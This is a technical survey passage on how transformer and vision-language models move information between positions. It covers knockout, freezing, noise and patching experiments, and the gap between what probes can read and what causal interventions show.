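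Attention counts as extracting the answer when the vector it adds at the final position, projected onto the vocabulary, has the model's eventual answer as its top token. This happened in at least one layer for 76.7% of the queries in GPT-J and 68.2% in GPT-2 XL, so nearly a third of the GPT-2 XL queries showed no extraction by attention. MLP outputs at the final position of GPT-2 XL met the same criterion for 31.3% of queries. Extraction by attention fell to 30.2% when the final position could not attend to the subject, and to 31.5% when it could not attend to the other tokens. When it could attend only to itself and the last subject token, the rate was 44.4%.

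The head does more than copy the most prominent word in the subject's state. At extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among some 50,000 vocabulary tokens when that state was projected onto the vocabulary, but first in the attention output. Some heads store the needed association in their weights. In GPT-2 XL, 30.2% of extractions involved a head whose value and output matrices map one of the subject's tokens to the answer, such as a head in layer 37 that maps "iPod" to "Apple". These heads are mostly in layers 24 to 45, so a few reads of the subject may still matter near the end of this 48-layer network.

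### Attributes keep accumulating after the main reads

In both models, the attributes rate at the last subject token keeps rising through the layers, even after the final position has read the subject, and reaches nearly 50%. Yet the answer's dependence on the subject's states fades about two thirds of the way through the network, around layer 32 in GPT-2 XL and layer 19 in GPT-J. Geva and colleagues estimated this dependence by multiplying each state by the gradient of the answer's score.

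Their examples show what the state contains after that point. At layer 25 of GPT-2 XL, the state for the hockey player Mark Messier projects to words such as "Jr", "senior" and "era". At layer 35 the top tokens include "hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers", and at layer 40 they include "NHL", "Canucks" and "jersey". By layer 40, the final position has usually received most of the information it will get from this state, so changing the state there would usually do little to change what the model says about Messier, even though it contains plenty of relevant information. The late additions probably help the model predict the word right after "Messier".

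The attributes rate might rise even if the information is constant, because projecting a state onto the vocabulary only approximates what the state contains, and the approximation is poorer in early layers. Geva and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the whole trend, since the rate is low for the embeddings themselves and still increases over the last few layers, where the projection is more accurate. Their argument is strongest for the late layers, which matter most here, because the projection should be most reliable there. The early part of the curve is less certain. The measure also counts words related to the subject, so a high rate doesn't prove that the particular answer is decodable.

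### Later transformers

GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021) are far smaller than current models. Researchers have since found the same transfer in other models, but their findings have complicated the account of how the subject's state is built.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measures the size of the vector that attention carries from the subject's tokens to the last token of LLaMA-3-8B. The vector is largest in the middle layers for correct answers and for false answers that draw on the subject. It is smaller for false answers that don't. Its size alone doesn't establish that the answer depends on these reads, but knockout can. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) used knockout on prompts in English and other languages, and in both groups, blocking the final position from reading the subject or the relation caused large drops in layers 10 to 20.

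*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) applies the method to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which are not transformers and pass information along the sequence through a running memory. It reports that blocking the flow from the subject to the final token in late-intermediate layers clearly lowers the answer's probability in these models too.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) examined 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They restored module outputs at the last subject token, as Meng and colleagues had. Early MLPs had the largest effect in most GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen models early attention also had a large effect, sometimes larger than the MLPs'. The DeepSeek models they tested are Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further, and each mostly behaved like the model it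 came from.

Choe and colleagues' follow-up tests produced conflicting results. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, cutting out the attention layer with the most concentrated effect reduced the effect of restoration by only 8%, while cutting out the corresponding MLP layer reduced it by 84%. They suggest that information bypassed the blocked attention through other paths. When they instead set attention outputs to zero over five consecutive layers, blocking the early layers removed many of the subject's related words from its state. Even then, results were inconsistent in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

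These differences concern how the first layers assemble a fact at the subject's position. Choe and colleagues focus on the last subject token, so their experiments don't show when the final position reads the fact. But in one check, they used subjects only one token long and found that the token immediately after the subject had a larger effect in all the models they compared. That token may relay the fact, like position C in the earlier example.

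In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, they found an early site at the last subject token and a late site in the upper layers of the position that produces the answer. Attention dominated the late site. Early attention made an extra contribution at the early site of Qwen2.5-7B, but MLPs still had the larger effect there.

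### Masked diffusion models

Park and Jo also traced two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Such a model starts with blank (masked) positions and fills them in over several passes. Every position can attend to every other one, including those to its right. Park and Jo analysed a single pass and measured the answer's probability at the first masked position. The earlier argument still holds within one pass, because the prediction at a masked position uses only the final-layer state at that position.

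Both diffusion models had their early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and their late site at the answer's position, mainly in attention. The causal mask can't explain the early site's location, because every token of a name can attend to the whole name in these models. LLaDA is the stronger test because its developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights.

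The effect at the early site was weaker in the diffusion models, however. Park and Jo measured the share of the lost probability that restoration at the last subject token recovered at its best layer. They split each model's facts into thirds by how probable the model had found the correct answer in the clean run:

| Model | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
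| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 17.7% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| Dream-7B | 33.6% | 34.1% | 52.6% |

The gap remained when Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair had given similar probabilities. LLaDA's peak was 18 to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41 to 72% as high as Qwen's. They conclude that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions. If so, a weak effect from patching one state in a diffusion model is weaker evidence that the patch came too late, since other positions may supply the same fact.

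Two other studies of diffusion models differ on the details of the early site. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) hides the subject behind mask tokens instead of adding noise, because the models are trained with masks. In LLaDA-8B, attention in the first layer assembles the state that the early MLPs then read, and the result also holds in Dream-7B. *TimeROME-DLM* (2026) adds noise to the subject at every pass and finds the effect in the residual stream at roughly layers 8 to 19, but no single early MLP accounts for it. The effect was also strongest in the early passes, so in these models the effect of an intervention depends on the pass as well as the layer.

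## How late can the earlier positions be overwritten without changing the answer?

Tracing and attention knockout usually follow one piece of information, such as the subject of a factual statement. A broader test overwrites every position except the final one at some layer. This also destroys any copies stored at positions in between, so if the answer survives, the final position must already hold the information needed to produce it. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz ran this test and several variants at different depths of four models, without retraining any of them. In most cases, overwriting the earlier positions changed the answers substantially up to some depth, called the transition layer, and much less after it.

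### What each manipulation isolates

In the noise test, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the states of all earlier positions after layer $k$ with random vectors and ran the remaining layers as usual. In one version they shuffled the numbers within each state, and in another they drew a new random vector and scaled it to the length of the original. Both versions remove the useful information from the earlier positions, so the model can answer only from the information already in the final position.

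Overwriting the earlier positions with noise also causes any head that still reads them to copy random content to the final position. This may include heads that normally attend mostly to the first token and add almost nothing, because the noise replaces that token's state too. A wrong answer is therefore harder to interpret than a right one, since it can mean either that the model still needed the earlier positions or that the random content disrupted an answer it already had.

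Freezing is milder because it keeps the content of the earlier states and only stops updating them:

$$h_t^l = h_t^k \quad \text{for all } t < T \text{ and } l > k.$$

Later heads can still read the country at "Italy". The model loses only what the layers after $k$ would have added there. In the earlier toy model, the number at A never changes, so freezing A has no effect at any depth, although noise at A before layer 3 would ruin the output.

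Freezing tests whether the answer depends on further processing at the earlier positions, while noise tests whether it depends on later layers reading from them. Suppose a model can still answer when the freeze starts at layer 15, but can answer with noise only when the noise starts at layer 22 or later. If the side effects of noise are small, the final position still reads from the earlier positions between those layers, but the information it uses was already there by layer 15.

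Swapping "Italy" for "France" changes only the country's tokens and inserts ordinary states, so it has smaller side effects than adding noise. But a late swap can leave the answer unchanged even if information about the country has not yet reached the final position, because another token may carry a copy that reaches it later. Noise at all earlier positions removes that copy too.

In the last manipulation, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz skipped the attention block in every layer from a given depth upwards and kept only the MLPs. This stops those layers from reading earlier positions and adds no random content. It also stops the final position from attending to itself and changes the input to every later MLP, so accuracy could drop for reasons other than missing information about earlier tokens.

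### Results by task

In the simplest task, the model names the capitals of 194 countries, with one worked example in the prompt so that it gives only the name. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, each with 32 layers. All three answered about as well as normal when the freeze covered roughly the top half of the layers, or when the noise came in roughly the top 30%. Swapping countries no longer changed the answer when the swap was made in the top third of the layers.

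The swap shows that the models stop using the country's own tokens about two thirds of the way up the layers. Noise stops changing the answer at a similar depth, so on this task the final position doesn't seem to depend on copies held by other tokens much beyond that point.

In almost every combination of model and manipulation, accuracy was close to chance up to some layer and rose steeply after it. That layer ranged from 8 (freezing Llama 2) to 25 (shuffling the states of Yi), a spread of more than half the network even on one simple task.

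For arithmetic they used Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, because the others did very badly. The test had 110 two-number problems ("1+2=") and 1,210 three-number problems, all adding or subtracting single digits. Without intervention, Llemma solved about 80% of the two-number problems and 50% of the three-number ones. Freezing from layer 16 lowered accuracy only slightly, but noise was harmless only in about the last three layers, or the top 10%. Accuracy also rose gradually with depth. The digits' states were evidently good enough by the middle of the network, and the final position probably kept using them until near the end.

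Skipping attention always reduced arithmetic accuracy to chance. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token is critical in these problems, so the model must use attention throughout. That fits the noise results for most of the network but not for the top 10% of layers, where replacing every number and operator with noise did little harm. In those layers, the damage more likely comes from side effects of skipping attention, such as the final position no longer being able to attend to itself.

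The other two tasks are closer to ordinary use. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz sampled 1,000 examples from SQuAD, each a question about a paragraph that contains the answer. They also had the models summarise 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and scored the summaries by word overlap with reference summaries.

| Task | Model | Freezing costs little from | Noise costs little from |
|---|---|---|---|
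| Capitals | Llama 2, Mistral, Yi | about layer 15 | about layers 20–25 |
| Arithmetic | Llemma | layer 16 | about the last 3 layers |
| SQuAD | Llama 2 | layers 18–20 | layers 25–27 |
| SQuAD | Yi | layer 25 | never fully |
| SQuAD | Mistral | layer 30 | never fully |
| Summaries | Llama 2 | about layer 20 | substantial loss |
| Summaries | Mistral | never fully, but close | substantial loss |
| Summaries | Yi | top layers | top layers |

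The clearest exception is Mistral on SQuAD, which matched its normal accuracy only when the freeze began after layer 30 of 32, so even the late processing of the paragraph and question contributed to its answers. Under noise, Mistral and Yi still improved sharply around layers 15 to 23, but neither recovered fully. Noise after layer 32 cannot change the next token, so their remaining losses must come through reads in the last few layers. These results don't show whether those reads carried needed information or only the noise.

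Skipping attention gave results similar to shuffling on all tasks except arithmetic. For example, Llama 2 regained its normal score on SQuAD when the skipping began at about layer 27.

A swap that leaves a one-word answer intact may still alter a longer output, because the model attends to the earlier tokens again for every token it generates. In a summary, a small error at one step also changes the text that all later steps build on.

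### Skipping layers only at earlier tokens

Newer models show a similar decline. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at every position up to a randomly chosen token, leaving those positions in the state they had before that layer. They then measured how much this changed what higher layers added at later tokens. For each pair of layers, they took the largest relative change across all positions and prompts, so a small result is more informative than a small average would be.

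Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half at only the earlier tokens had little effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. It also changed the model's later predictions much less than skipping a layer in the first half did. When they skipped the same late layers at all positions, including the one making the prediction, the output changed about as much as when they skipped early layers. The late layers therefore matter, but mainly for the prediction at their own position.

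Llama 3.1 8B and 405B gave similar results, as did the instruction-tuned 70B model, although every layer mattered somewhat more in that model. The pattern was weaker in Qwen 3. In Qwen 3 32B, early layers hardly used each other's outputs at preceding tokens, and large amounts of information began to move between tokens only around layer 40 of 64. A single layer seemed to transfer most of it. The late layers still had less influence on future predictions, but a patch at layer 35, past the halfway point, would still precede most of the transfer.

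Skipping a layer is like freezing the state for one layer. Everything written earlier remains in the stream, so if the output doesn't change, later tokens don't depend on what that layer adds, but they may still read the rest of the state. Csordás and colleagues also tested removing the content by replacing the state at one position and layer with an average state. They recorded the largest change in the model's probabilities for the answer tokens. In a simple arithmetic example in Llama 3.1 8B, all tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network and had little effect after that. The result was less clear for a question that required combining two facts, but replacing states in the second half again had little effect. The Qwen 3 models kept using information from the prompt into higher layers.

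This seems to conflict with Llemma's sensitivity to noise in the upper layers, but Csordás and colleagues changed one position at a time and inserted an average state, which should disturb the final position less than random vectors at every position. They also used different models and illustrated the result with individual prompts, so the two experiments don't show that arithmetic in general has an early or a late transition.

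He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, used something close to the freeze to speed up current models. For every prompt token except the last, they skipped about the last third of the layers but still computed those layers' keys and values from the unchanged states. The last prompt token and all generated tokens went through the full network. Skipping 10 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the average score on eight benchmarks from 70.2 to 68.5. Skipping 12 of 36 layers in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered the average on twelve benchmarks from 74.0 to 73.2.

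The losses were small even on tasks with long answers. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Llama's score fell from 79.7 to 77.3. He and colleagues compared this with ShortGPT, a method that removes whole layers at every position, including the final one. Llama scored 0.4 with a quarter of its layers removed this way. ShortGPT chooses its layers by a different criterion, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is so large that this difference probably doesn't explain all of it.

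*POP* is a less disruptive test than Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's freeze, because each generated token keeps its own upper-layer states. Its results mainly concern the prompt. They cannot show that the upper layers have stopped attending to the prompt, since *POP* still supplies those layers with the prompt's keys and values.

### Removing an image partway through

Vision-language models allow a cleaner version of the noise test. They convert an image into hundreds of tokens that sit among the prompt's text tokens. An experimenter can delete all the image tokens after a given layer, so that later heads can't read them, while leaving the text tokens' states intact. Unlike noise, deletion adds no random content.

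Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, removed all image tokens from the last 5, 10 or 15 layers of eight models for the whole of each answer. The models had to describe their reasoning briefly before answering. WeMath consists of multiple-choice mathematics problems with figures, and HallusionBench of yes/no questions about images. Scores for three Qwen3-VL models, in per cent, were as follows:

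| Model and benchmark | No removal | Last 5 layers | Last 10 layers | Last 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B (28 layers), WeMath | 57.1 | 55.5 | 39.3 | 30.3 |
| 8B (36 layers), WeMath | 72.3 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 52.1 |
| 32B (64 layers), WeMath | 74.3 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 53.9 |
| 8B, HallusionBench | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 68.9 |
| 32B, HallusionBench | 75.7 | 75.7 | 73.6 | 69.3 |

Removing the image from the last five layers hardly changed the scores. Removing it from fifteen layers lowered the two larger models' scores by about 20 points on WeMath but only 5 to 6 on HallusionBench. HallusionBench's yes/no format may explain part of this difference, because a model that guesses still gets many answers right. Scores on LogicVista, a set of visual logic problems, were more sensitive. The 8B model's score fell from 50.9 to 47.5, 40.0 and 26.1 as the removal grew from 5 to 15 layers.

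Accuracy can also hide changes in the model's answers. When Sammani and Deligiannis removed the image from the last 15 layers of Qwen3-VL-4B, its HallusionBench answers grew from 109 to 268 tokens on average, while its score fell from 74.6 to 68.0. They suggest the longer answers may compensate for the missing image.

They also deleted the image from all layers after the model had generated a certain number of tokens. On LogicVista, the 8B model scored 34.4 when they deleted it after 50 tokens and 49.1 when they deleted it after 200. By 200 tokens, the generated text probably contained much of what the model needed from the image, so later tokens could get that information from the text.

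Older models with shorter answers show an equally late transition. In *HiDrop*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) removed every image token from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers. Performance collapsed when they removed the tokens in the early or middle layers, but hardly changed when they removed them beyond layer 24. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that discarding the image from layer 26 onward changed accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, from 61.95 to 61.91.

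The length of the output affects how early the image can be removed. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, gave LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models the same images and asked for either a single-token choice or a longer text. Single-token choices stayed accurate with earlier removal, while captions approached their normal quality only when the image stayed until the later layers. When two of the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, early removal hurt their final answers more than when they answered immediately.

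Ghosh and colleagues then kept the image tokens but replaced their states at one layer with those from an earlier layer, much as freezing does. The captions kept almost the same meaning, even when the two layers were far apart. As with the text models, the later layers depended far more on access to the content than on further processing of it.

Doing the same to the text states changed the captions more as the gap grew. But the text includes the final position, so this swap also undid some of the processing that produces the prediction. The experiment therefore doesn't show that earlier text tokens need more processing than image tokens.

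### What sets the transition layer

Below the last layer, the transition depends on which layers contain the heads that read the needed information, and on how much of that information the manipulation destroys. For capitals, for example, the transition comes at about the middle of the network with freezing and around two thirds of the way up with noise.

How late the earlier positions matter depends more on the kind of task than on its difficulty. Llemma's curves for problems with two and three numbers looked alike, although it solved far fewer of the three-number problems. Csordás and colleagues found no shift to later layers as mathematics problems became harder or questions involved more steps. But arithmetic remained sensitive to noise until much later layers than questions about capitals did, and tasks that retrieve an item from the prompt can also require late layers to read from earlier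 positions.

Models of the same depth can also differ. Llama 2 and Mistral both have 32 layers, but on SQuAD a freeze became harmless around layer 20 in one and around layer 30 in the other.

The point after which earlier positions can be overwritten with little effect isn't a fixed fraction of depth, even within one model family. Removing the image from the last 10 of 36 layers (28%) lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's WeMath score by under 2 points. Removing it from the last 15 of 64 layers (23%) lowered the 32B model's score by about 20. In both models the steep drop came between 10 and 15 layers from the end, a similar number of layers but a very different share of the network.

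Other model families scale more evenly. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) repeated the layer-skipping and erasure tests on Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The answer's dependence on earlier layers fell in the second half of each model, at about the same relative depth regardless of size.

Hu and colleagues also tried to express where a model stops building new features as a single fraction, the effective depth ratio. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, the ratio was 0.64 when they used the point where layers switch from opposing the residual stream to reinforcing it. It was 0.93 when they used the point where the intermediate prediction comes close to the final one, and 0.96 when they compared the top five predicted words. They caution that the prediction-based measures are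 somewhat unstable, and one model's ratio was 0.07 on GSM8K but 0.89 on contest mathematics.

None of these ratios directly measures when the final position stops reading earlier tokens. A model can finish those reads at 60% of its depth and use the next 30% to turn the result into a prediction. To find the transition layer, an experimenter has to repeat the intended intervention at different layers, on the model and task being studied.

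## Can information be readable at a position and have no effect there?

Yes, information can be readable at a position and have no effect there. After the last layer, this follows from the architecture. Below the last layer, showing it requires an experiment that probes and intervenes on the same positions at the same layers. Researchers who ran such experiments found some states that have no effect on the output even though a probe can recover the information from them, and others that affect the output even though a probe recovers little.

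### A transformer that counts objects

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned ViT-B/32, a 12-layer vision transformer, to count black shapes. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Each image held 1 to 10 objects, either squares that filled one patch or rectangles that filled three. The fine-tuned model counted perfectly, even on new images.

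The model predicts the count from the last state of an extra token, the classification token, so this token acts as the final position. Every position can attend to every other, as in the diffusion models, but the argument about the last layer still holds.

In the basic experiment, one image contains objects A and B and the other contains only A. Huang and Chang copied states from one run into the other at each layer and measured the logit difference between "2" and "1".

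| State copied | Direction | Prediction flips in |
|---|---|---|
| Object B | from two objects into one | early layers |
| Empty space where B was | from one object into two | early layers |
| Object A | from two objects into one | middle layers |
| Object A | from one object into two | middle layers |
| Classification token | either direction | final layers |

The result for object A is surprising because A is in both images. Its patch must contain some information about the rest of the image by the middle layers, and copying that information into the other run shifts the prediction towards the count for the original image.

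Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to read the count from one object patch, one background patch or the classification token. All the probes did badly in the early layers. The classification-token probe passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, where the object-patch probe improved steadily but stayed imprecise. The object-patch probe passed 90% only in the final layers, where copying object patches no longer changed the prediction.

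In late layers, the count is readable at the object patches but has no effect there, like the country at "Italy". The country is present at "Italy" from the start, but no single object contains the total count, so attention must have brought it to the patches. By the end, the count is readable even at background patches.

In the middle layers the mismatch is reversed, and a patch can change the prediction even though the probe scores low. This is probably because the probe has to identify the exact total out of ten possibilities, while the patch only has to make 2 more likely than 1, for which a rough sign of other objects is enough. Results with larger counts fit this explanation. Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's state from an image with four objects into one that held only the rectangle. In layers 7 to 9 the prediction rose from 1 to 2, not to 4, and from layer 10 it was back at 1.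 Copying one of the squares as well raised it to 3 at most, and copying two squares never produced 4. A linear probe can also miss information that a state holds in a nonlinear form, so a low score doesn't prove that the information is absent.

The classification token is more puzzling because the model's answer is computed from it. A probe can read the count from this token by the middle layers, but replacing the token's state has no effect before the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding new signals from the patches to the token, which would outweigh the inserted state.

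A change to the earlier toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose B reads A with weight 0.1 at layer 3 and 0.9 at layer 4, instead of the other way round. After layer 3, B holds +0.1 or −0.1, and a probe can read the sign perfectly. But if we replace +0.1 with −0.1, the read at layer 4 still adds +0.9, and the output falls only from +10 to +8.

Huang and Chang call their account preliminary. They infer from the patching results when the classification token reads the patches, without blocking any attention. They confirmed the patterns on 20 image pairs, but in only one trained model. Knocking out attention between the patches and the classification token, layer by layer, would test this timing more directly.

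### Quotients that don't reach the answer

In the counting model, nobody knows in advance which intermediate quantities the network should compute. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task where a formula supplies them. The model receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and must give the digit that multiplies $B^D$ when $N$ is written in base $B$:

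$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For example, $255 = 15 \times 16 + 15$, so in base 16 the answer is 15 for both $D = 0$ and $D = 1$, and 0 for $D = 2$. An obvious method is to compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, drop the fraction and take the remainder after division by $B$. Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers from different random starting weights. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases held out of training.

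In the test prompts, $D$ comes after $N$ and $B$, so its token can attend to both. Linear probes on that token's state recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 1.00 and the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96 at the best layer. A regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotient. Judging by the probes alone, the model seems to divide at the position of $D$ and pass the quotient on to the answer.

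Darade and Thorat tested this by blocking the positions that produce the answer from attending to $D$'s token. They number the layers from 0 to 9:

| Layers where the reads are blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

Reads in layers 4 to 9 are almost unnecessary, though the quotient is still readable at $D$ in those layers. The reads that matter most are in the first few layers, especially layer 1. But the quotient is already readable at $D$ in those layers too, so blocking the early reads doesn't show whether they carry it.

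To find out, they replaced the keys and values that the answer positions receive from $D$'s token with those from a donor prompt. They did this at every layer and left the state at the token itself unchanged. For each prompt that a model answered correctly, they used three donor prompts with different answers. One differed only in $N$, one only in $B$ and one only in $D$.

When the donor had a different $N$ or $B$, the models gave the original answer every time, whereas the answer would have changed if these reads carried the quotient. When the donor had a different $D$, they gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. The answer positions therefore use this token to select which digit to report, but they don't get the quotient from it. Swapping in layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases on average (43 to 81% across the three models), so the transfer isn't confined to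 one layer.

A search for the attention connections that the models need gave a similar result. Darade and Thorat kept about a fifth of the possible connections and still obtained 93.40% accuracy. In the remaining network, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the answer positions along mostly separate paths. The study doesn't break down the computation at the answer positions, so the models may still compute a quotient there.

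### What an untrained network adds

A probe can recover the quotient well from a position that never passes it on, partly because it takes little training to make the quotient decodable there. Darade and Thorat ran the same probes on the networks with their initial random weights, and the quotient was already substantially decodable, in some cases nearly as well as after training. A network with random weights hasn't learned to divide, but its attention still mixes the digits of $N$ and $B$ into the state at $D$, and its MLPs turn the mixture into many nonlinear features. A regression on the 384 numbers in the state can combine these features into a good approximation of the quotient.

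Darade and Thorat therefore measured how much training closed the gap between the untrained network's $R^2$ and a perfect 1. For instance, a rise from 0.90 to 0.93 would close 30% of the gap. Training closed 98% of the gap for $B^D$ at $D$'s token in the first layer, and 89% for the final answer at an answer position in the last layer. It never closed more than 33% for the quotients at $D$'s token.

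The baseline shows that an $R^2$ of 0.96 is poor evidence that the model learned to compute a quotient for later use. The quotient could still be used, since training could make later layers depend on a quantity that was already available with random weights. Only the swap of keys and values rules out such use through this route.

Training may also add information about the quotient at $D$ even if the model doesn't use it there. Darade and Thorat point out that the same MLP weights run at every position, so weights trained to compute something at the answer positions may also produce related quantities elsewhere.

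The training data also discouraged the models from using a quotient at $D$. The prompts presented $N$, $B$ and $D$ in all six possible orders. In four of these, $N$ or $B$ comes after $D$, where the causal mask hides it from $D$'s token. A model that relied on a quotient at that token would have failed on those prompts. The experiment shows that a clearly readable intermediate result can be irrelevant to the answer, but it gives little idea of how often this happens in models trained on ordinary text.

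### Three reasons for having no effect

Probing succeeds and patching fails at the late object patches, at $D$'s token and at "Italy", but for different reasons. Attention may already have copied the information to other positions, the information may have arrived too late for other positions to use, or later positions may read the state without taking that information from it.

Grammatical number in BERT, a 12-layer transformer that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, is a clear example of information that remains at a position after being copied elsewhere. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri et al., 2022) uses sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", with "goes" hidden. The model should prefer "goes" to "go" because "boy" is singular. At every layer, a linear probe on the noun's state identifies the noun as singular or plural almost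 perfectly.

Lasri and colleagues then erased grammatical number from the model's states by training a linear probe, removing the direction it used, and repeating this until no linear probe could find the number. Erasing it at the noun made the model worse at choosing the verb only up to layer 8, while erasing it at the masked verb did harm only after layer 9. The noun's state still contains its number in the last layers, but the model no longer uses it there to choose the verb. Removing the directions learned from verbs did no harm at the noun, so general damage from the erasure doesn't explain the effect in the earlier layers.

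The hidden verb behaves like the classification token. A probe can read the grammatical number there by the middle layers, but erasing it at that depth doesn't hurt the model's accuracy. Lasri and colleagues also probed the layers above each erasure and found that accuracy fell when the number did not reappear in them. An early erasure at the verb has little effect because later layers read the number again from other positions. This is more direct support for the explanation Huang and Chang proposed for their model.

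The verb gets most of its information about the noun's grammatical number through other words, not directly from the noun. Blocking the verb's attention to the noun, even over many layers, reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points, whereas blocking every token's attention to the noun reduced it by up to 40.

Information can also arrive at a position after the last useful read, as the exact count does at the object patches. The same is probably true of the attributes that keep accumulating at a subject's name in GPT-2 XL after the main reads. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found another example in three vision-language models. They gave each model the same content as an image and as text, such as a picture of several objects and a list of their names. The image tokens' states gradually came to resemble those of the matching text, but the resemblance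 became strong only in late layers, after later positions had read the image.

Intervening at earlier layers distinguishes leftover information from information that arrives too late. Erasing the number at the noun changes the answer if the experimenter does it early enough, but changing information that arrives too late at a position doesn't alter the answer at any layer.

The quotient at $D$ is an example of information that never travels along an active route. The answer positions read that token at layers where the quotient is available, but they take only the requested digit position from it. Rhyming may be another example, in much larger models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked models to complete a couplet whose first line ends in a word such as "fright". In the largest Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, a probe on the line break could often predict the rhyming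 word the model would write about eight tokens later.

Ma and Rui then replaced the state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B this had almost no effect at any layer, while replacing the state at the rhyme word did redirect the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B the effect moved from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. Replacing the line break's state after layer 33 produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples, but this estimate is uncertain (48 to 78%) because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. Probe results were strong in all three models, so they couldn't have shown which one uses the line break. Ma and Rui suggest that a line break may accumulate information because it attends to the rhyme word, even if no later position reads it from there.

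A probe may also rely on features within a single state that hardly affect the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* finds this at the final position. Sharma and colleagues find that removing a probe's directions can have little effect in small transformers trained on nested brackets.

The experimenter can tell these situations apart by repeating both tests at several layers:

| Why the information has no effect | When a probe can read it | What interventions show |
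|---|---|---|
| Left over after copying | before and after the copy | an effect in earlier layers that later disappears |
| Arrived too late | only after the useful reads | no layer where changing this information matters |
| Never travelled the route | while later positions still read the state | changing other information there matters, but changing this doesn't |

A patch that has no effect is also weak evidence that the old and new states are similar. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) replaced the image-token states in the final layers of Qwen2-VL-2B with those from layers 2 to 4, and the output hardly changed. The paper concludes that the image tokens are fully processed from the start. But few attention reads of these states remain at that depth, so quite different states might have given the same result.

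### Can the model use the information if it arrives earlier?

If a late state has no effect only because the reads are over, moving it to an earlier layer should make it useful again. Back-patching does this. The experimenter runs a prompt, records the state at one position after layer $l_s$, and runs the same prompt again with that state inserted at the same position after an earlier layer $l_d$:

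$$h_t^{l_d} \leftarrow h_t^{l_s}, \qquad l_d < l_s.$$

In a 32-layer model, other positions can read a state recorded after layer 28 in the four remaining layers. If that state is inserted after layer 10 instead, they can read it in 22 layers, and the MLPs in layers 11 to 28 process it a second time.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, introduced the method for two-hop questions, which require the model to look up one fact to find another. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, the model must first find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues selected questions that a model got wrong although it could answer each step separately. They also excluded questions it could answer without the song or without the word "performer", since it might be guessing from association.

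"Hopping Too Late" suggests that models may fail two-step questions because they finish the first step too late. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the model would identify John Lennon at the title's last token in its early layers, copy that information to the final position in the middle layers, and look up his spouse there in the upper layers. If it identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse.

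To see when the first step finishes, they used Patchscopes, which inserts a state into a different prompt designed to make the model describe what the state represents. From the state at "Imagine", it produced the intermediate answer in 41 to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the model had answered the full question correctly. In Llama 3 8B, it first produced the intermediate answer at layer 8.9 on average for questions the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 for questions it got wrong. Four of the six models showed this delay.

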